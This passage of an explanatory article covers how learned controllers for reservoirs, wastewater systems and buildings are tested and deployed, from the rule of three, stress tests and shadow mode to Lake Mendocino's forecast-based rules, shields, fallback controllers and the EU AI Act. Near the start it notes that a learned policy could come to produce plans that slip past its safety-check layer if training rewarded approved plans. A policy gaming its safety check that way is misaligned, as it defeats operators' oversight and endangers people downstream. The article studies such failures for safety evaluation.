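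The check misses these unsafe plans because it only detects inconsistency. If the model underestimates nitrous oxide in the same way in the single run and in every segmented run, the runs match and the plan passes. Simethy and colleagues found that this problem grew with the length of the plan. When plans had 24 steps instead of 16, the check stopped none of 194 unsafe plans using cuts at the largest changes, and 48 using the search for the worst cuts.

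They also warn that someone could evade the check with a plan that avoids large changes at important moments. A learned policy could learn to produce such plans without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded plans that the layer approved.

### What a clean record can show

In a smaller test, Simethy and colleagues had the layer choose one plan from each of three groups, and it never chose an unsafe one. They give a 95% interval of 0 to 70.8% for its failure rate, so the three successes are weak evidence that the rate is low.

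The same arithmetic applies to years without a flood. If the chance of failure is p in each year and the years are independent, the probability of n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For very small n the exact formula is more accurate, and it gives the limits below.

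| Independent years without a failure | 95% upper limit on failures per year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

(The limit of 70.8% for three trials is higher than the 63% here because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.)

Thirty years without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% a year. Supporting a claim of less than 1% a year takes about 300 years without a failure, or about 470 years in total if one failure occurs.

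Counting storms instead of years does not lower the upper limit on the failure rate. Thirty years with ten storms each give 300 storms. If none causes a failure, the limit is about 1% per storm, which at ten storms a year is again nearly 10% a year.

The test years must also be ones that were not used to tune the policy. The tuned rule for Oroville Dam produced no spills in almost 29 years of hindcasts, but the search had chosen it for its performance in those same years. The result therefore can't be used to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of a spill. The same result in new years would put that limit at about 10%.

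A simulator can run 10,000 years overnight. If no failures occur, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.03% a year on the failure rate. That limit applies only to the simulated system and doesn't allow for errors in the environment model. If the simulated weather comes from a statistical generator fitted to 30 years of real weather, the rarest storms depend mainly on the generator's assumptions. Generating synthetic forecasts for the historical record doesn't add new storms to it.

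### Stress tests with larger storms

A *stress test* runs a policy in conditions worse than any on record. The evaluator multiplies the rain or inflow of a recorded storm by 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the policy fails. Suppose a recorded storm raises a closed basin by 40 centimetres. A policy that frees 50 centimetres beforehand and one that frees 60 centimetres both have a perfect score on that storm, but the stress test shows that the first fails when the storm is more than 1.25 times as large and the second when it is more than 1.5 times as large.

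Testing in simulation can also show how a policy fails. One policy may let the water rise a centimetre above the limit as the storm grows, while another may suddenly keep the gates shut because it was not trained on such readings. The evaluator can add a failed gauge or a stuck gate to find combinations of storm and fault that the policy cannot handle.

If the evaluator enlarges the forecast along with the storm, the policy receives a proportionate warning and drains more. Leaving the forecast at its original size is a harsher test, because the policy prepares for a smaller storm than the one that arrives. The evaluation should include this harsher case, since forecasts have often been too low in extreme events.

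Stress tests do not measure how likely a policy is to fail in service, because the evaluator chooses the cases. If a policy fails in 5 of 100 enlarged storms, that does not mean it has a 5% chance of failing in service. Sim2Signal likewise includes settings in which 50 or 70% of sensors fail. These rates were deliberately set higher than those field studies had found, and they are not forecasts of how often sensors fail.

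To get the probability of failure, the evaluator must multiply the chance of failure in a storm of a given size by the chance that such a storm occurs. Suppose a policy floods the town in 80% of simulated storms at least 1.5 times as large as the worst on record. If such storms occur once in 100 years on average, this adds about 0.8 percentage points to the annual risk of flooding. If they occur once in 1,000 years, it adds 0.08 points. The probability of thirty years without such a storm is 74% in the first case and 97% in the second, so the evaluator can hardly tell from the local record which rate is right.

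Larger storms are also further from the data used to check the model, and multiplying the rainfall may not produce a realistic storm. A real storm might last longer, fall on ground that is already saturated, or break a levee that the simulator treats as fixed, as happened in Forlì.

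## From simulation to live operation

An operator can learn some things about a policy only on the real system, such as whether its data arrive in time and how the water responds to actions nobody has tried there. Handing control to the policy in stages limits the risk.

| Stage | Who decides | What it adds to simulation | Reasons to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Operators, whatever the policy proposes | Whether the policy copes with live data, and where it disagrees with operators | It fails when data are missing, or proposes forbidden actions |
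| Advice | Operators, after seeing the proposal | Whether operators can use the proposals, and the results of those they accept | Operators keep finding faults in the proposals, or stop checking them |
| Narrow control | The policy, within tight limits | The real system's response to the policy's own actions | Measurements depart from predictions, or the system comes too close to a safety limit |
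| Wider control | The policy, in most conditions | Results over whole seasons and in rarer weather | The equipment, the forecasting system or the policy changes |

*Shadow mode* means running a policy on live data without letting it act, and comparing its choices with the operators'. It can reveal problems that may not appear in cleaned archive data, such as a late forecast or a gauge stuck at its last reading. But it can't show what would have happened if the policy's choices had been carried out where they differed from the operators'.

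Suppose a basin stands at 20 centimetres on Monday. The policy would drain it to 10, but the operators keep the gates shut, and on Tuesday the gauge still reads 20. If the evaluator gives the policy the real level each day, the test never shows how the effects of its decisions accumulate. The evaluator can instead calculate a separate level for the policy, starting Tuesday at 10 centimetres. This lets the effects accumulate over a season, but the calculated level contains the environment model's errors.

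In shadow mode, close agreement between the policy and the operators is only partly reassuring. If they agree on 95% of decisions, the real outcomes are evidence about the policy's choices in those cases. The other 5% include the policy's possible improvements and its new risks, but shadow mode doesn't show what would have happened if the policy's choices had been carried out.

When a policy only advises operators, they see real outcomes only for the proposals they accept. Operators will tend to accept proposals that already look safe, so good results from accepted proposals can overstate how well the policy would do alone. A log of rejected proposals, with the reasons for rejection, helps correct this overestimate.

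Narrow control is the first stage in which the policy's actions affect the system. The limits should be tight enough for operators to reverse a mistake before it does harm. A retrained policy should return to shadow mode because the earlier policy's record may not apply to it.

### Lake Mendocino's path to a new manual

Lake Mendocino's release rules were engineered rather than learned, but they went through a similar process. It began in May 2016, when the Army Corps of Engineers added a sentence to its regulations allowing operators to use forecasts in planning. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, point out that the change did not define how they should use them.

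The table lists the main steps. The third column shows how much water operators could hold above the old guide curve in winter. A water year runs from October to September.

| Water year | Step | Extra storage allowed (million m³) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Preliminary assessment and mock operations | None | 6% more water on 10 May in the mock test |
| 2018 | Minor deviation from the manual | 7.2 | Did not formally use the new forecast tools |
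| 2019 | Major deviation | 14.4 | About 12 million m³ more in mid-March, no gain by early April |
| 2020 | Major deviation | 14.4 | 19% more water at the end of winter |
| 2021–2025 | Further major deviations | 14.4 | About 37 million m³ saved over the last three years |
| 2026 | New operating manual | 14.4 | 20% more water in the first year |

In *Preliminary viability assessment of Lake Mendocino forecast informed reservoir operations*, Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2017) examined whether forecasts could improve water supply without weakening flood protection. They left implementation to a later study.

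The mock operations test applied the ensemble rule to a model of the lake, using forecasts the river forecast centre had prepared in real time. According to *Real-time Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a 2017 Mock Operations Test* (2018), the simulated lake held 6% more water on 10 May than the real one, with no increase in flows above flood stage downstream. Because the test compared a model with a real lake, the 6% difference includes any error in the model as well as the effect of the rule.

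The project team next sought a major *deviation*, which is temporary permission to depart from the operating manual. It applied in November 2017 and received approval exactly a year later. The deviation allowed operators to store up to 11,650 acre-feet (14.4 million cubic metres), a tenth of the lake's capacity, above the guide curve. The hybrid rule they used kept a guide curve and added a buffer managed with ensemble forecasts. Its output was advisory, and the Corps' San Francisco district still decided on releases.

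*Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) reports that in February 2019 the forecasts failed to show that a storm would stall over the river basin, so the operators had less warning than they expected. They still managed the lake safely during the flood. The team's simulations favoured letting the lake refill from 15 February instead of 1 March, but the district was reluctant to include this change after the poor forecast, so the 2020 deviation kept the same storage limits as before.

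Live operation also revealed objectives that not everyone on the team had known about. Keeping the lake above 750 feet in spring blocked access to a campground, which hurt the local economy. Operators also considered any use of the emergency spillway a failure, although its designers had expected it to be used in floods rarer than once in 50 years. A simulation that scored spillway use by the design standard would not have penalized some events that the operators considered failures.

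During the deviations, a website ran four sets of rules side by side on each day's forecasts. These "virtual operations" were a form of shadow mode that used calculated storage levels. The website applied each set of rules strictly, but a Corps engineer could depart from them, so even a perfect lake model would not have predicted the actual releases exactly.

The final assessment compared the existing rules with four alternatives on 16 measures. In simulation, the ensemble rule without a guide curve raised median storage on 10 May by 27%, more than any other option. The team rejected it for now because operators did not have enough confidence in it. They recommended a version of the hybrid rule with the earlier refill date, which raised median storage by 20%.

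The team expected a new manual in water year 2022, but the US Army Corps of Engineers approved it on 8 October 2025. The manual gives water managers discretion over the extra storage. The Corps' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice of the draft environmental assessment, describes decisions based on five-day forecasts with a single predicted flow, not on the 15-day ensemble. The ensemble tool is still used for advice. According to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, the agency sends the Corps its forecasts and recommended releases at least once a day in winter and spring.

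Operators therefore have permanent authority to use forecasts, but no algorithm has been given control of the dam. The permitted volume is the same as in 2019. This limit makes mistakes easier to reverse, because operators can release the extra water in about two days. Talbot and Yeates add one to three days for the water to pass the flood-prone town of Guerneville, so forecasts must be useful three to five days ahead.

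The results so far are compatible with the simulations. The hybrid rule used in 2019 and 2020 had a simulated median gain of 15%, and the real gains by the end of winter were zero in a wet year and 19% in a very dry one. But two winters are too few to confirm a median, and the real gains are partly calculated because nobody could run the lake under the old rules at the same time. Still, the benefit could be large in a dry spell. According to Sonoma Water, the water saved in February 2020 probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

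### Safeguards during live control

The fjord study describes plans to add a *shield* to block unsafe actions. A basic shield simulates the proposed action and, if the predicted water level is too high, replaces it with a safer one. The simulation must extend far enough ahead to leave time for a remedy. If a basin can't drain during a storm, a shield that checks only the next ten minutes will react too late to make room for the inflow.

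A shield built on the policy's own training model inherits that model's errors. Suppose the water stands at 20 centimetres, the limit is 25, and the policy's plan is to keep the gates shut for two days. The model predicts a rise of 2 centimetres a day, to 24, so the shield allows the plan. If the water actually rises 3 centimetres a day, it reaches 26. A shield based on the highest plausible inflow would have blocked the plan, but it would also cause some unnecessary releases in ordinary weather. The wastewater decision layer described earlier had a related weakness, because it could not detect an error that affected all its simulated runs in the same way.

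Lake Mendocino has a check of this kind for human decisions. A reservoir model called ResSim contains the dam's physical limits and the manual's rules, and Jasperse and colleagues call it the "gatekeeper" for releases. It can detect a release that is too large for the outlet or breaks a rule, but not a bad forecast, because it uses the same inflow forecasts that the proposed release was based on.

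A *fallback controller* is a simple, well-understood rule, such as a reservoir's old guide curve, that takes over when the policy or its data fail. The evaluator should test it from the states in which the policy may leave the system. If the forecast feed fails while Lake Mendocino holds all its permitted extra water, bringing the lake back down under the old rule still takes about two days.

Wider safety margins can protect against uncertain forecasts. In the earlier example, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations limited the chance of overflow to 5% per storm. If the forecasts in an ensemble have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the same rule gives a margin of 8.2 centimetres. But ensembles often understate the error. If the true standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the chance of overflow with that margin is 21%. The operator should therefore scale up the ensemble's spread using past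 errors, and keep a minimum margin for cases where every forecast in the ensemble fails to predict the storm.

Alarms can warn the operator when measurements depart from the model's predictions. A controller that makes a prediction every ten minutes makes 144 a day, so a low threshold would cause frequent false alarms. If errors are independent and normally distributed, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off by chance about once every 2.6 days, and one set at four about once every 110 days. Neither would catch a slow drift like the 0.1 millimetres per step in the earlier example. That drift adds up to 1.4 centimetres over a day, so a second alarm should compare measurements with a prediction made a day earlier.

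### Field results from heating and cooling

Heating and cooling systems are easier to test than flood gates because a mistake usually means discomfort or wasted energy. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on tests in real buildings. It recommends better experimental protocols, comparison with a measured baseline, and more attention to costs and labour.

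Long trials of learned controllers in homes are rare. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed tests across four studies. Three of the studies trained their controllers in simulators. Of these three, two reported energy savings of 27% and 26–32% against measured baselines, and the third reported cost savings of 11–21% against a simulated baseline. These figures don't include the savings each simulator predicted, so they can't show how large the sim-to-real gap was.

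Mulayim and colleagues ran a learned controller and a model predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both adjusted the thermostat setting, while the heat pump's own controls still ran its compressor and fans. The learned controller did not use a simulator. It first learned from past records to imitate the existing controls, then updated its model of the house and its priorities every day.

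| | Ordinary control | Predictive control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4%) |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Estimated share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

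The ranges are 95% intervals. The learned controller's lead in the first row disappears after the adjustment for indoor temperature, because much of its saving came from keeping the house cooler. Neither difference between the two controllers is statistically significant. The ordinary and predictive controls ran in the winter of 2022–23 and the learned one in early 2025, so changes in the household or the equipment could also have affected the comparison.

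The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first report came on its second day, when it let the house get cold. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that time. A simulator that scored comfort by the requested temperature would not have recorded a problem either time.

The controller planned a level of heating power but could only change the thermostat setting, and the resulting power sometimes differed greatly from the plan. It also measured temperature in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. During the month, the learned model came to imply that sunshine cools the house. The controller still saved energy, but a policy that keeps learning from such a model may behave differently the next month, in which case evidence from its first weeks would no longer describe it.

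A field trial can also overstate savings by measuring too small an area. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) attributes this to heat that moves between rooms. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, and their heaters work harder. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 reported trials that controlled the whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings.

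Their worked example is a simulated two-zone building during five cold days. The controller cut the heating cost of its own zone from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. Heating the other zone cost $1.21 more, leaving a real saving of $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's total cost. When energy prices change slowly, the relative error is

overestimate ÷ true saving = heat conductance to neighbouring zones ÷ heat conductance to the outdoors

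In the example, this ratio is 90 ÷ 45 = 2, so the true saving is about a third of the apparent one. For a room with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real. A trial on one of several connected reservoirs could mislead in the same way if water released from it used up flood storage in the next reservoir downstream.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Flood defences are not on this list, so a sea-gate controller may not count as high-risk. Providers must test high-risk systems before they enter service, against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. They must also make the systems resilient to errors and faults, which they can do with backup or fail-safe plans. These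 duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

The Act requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but this requirement does not specify how accurate a simulator must be or whether a test may use observed weather as a forecast. A provider could therefore meet its own threshold in a test that gives the policy perfect foresight of the weather, although a regulator might object that the data were unrepresentative.

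ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. Shields and fallback controllers can serve as such functions. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no minimum standard for simulators or forecasts.

The US Army Corps of Engineers addresses forecasts more directly. Its 2016 wording allows operators to plan with them, but says releases should follow a plan based on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". A 2024 law directs the Corps to include forecast-informed operation when it updates a reservoir's manual, with the same qualification. Talbot and Yeates say that such an update does not formally require a full assessment like Lake Mendocino's, though a full assessment brings greater benefits. It takes about four years, compared with two to three for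 the shorter versions. The Corps plans to publish further guidance later in 2026.

Approval of a release rule at one reservoir is weak evidence that the rule would be safe at another. Jasperse and colleagues limit their conclusions to Lake Mendocino, where large, relatively predictable Pacific storms cause almost all the floods. Rain forecasts are less skilful in the central and southeastern United States, where thunderstorms and tropical weather matter more. The same rule could need a wider safety margin there, even if the reservoir model were equally good.
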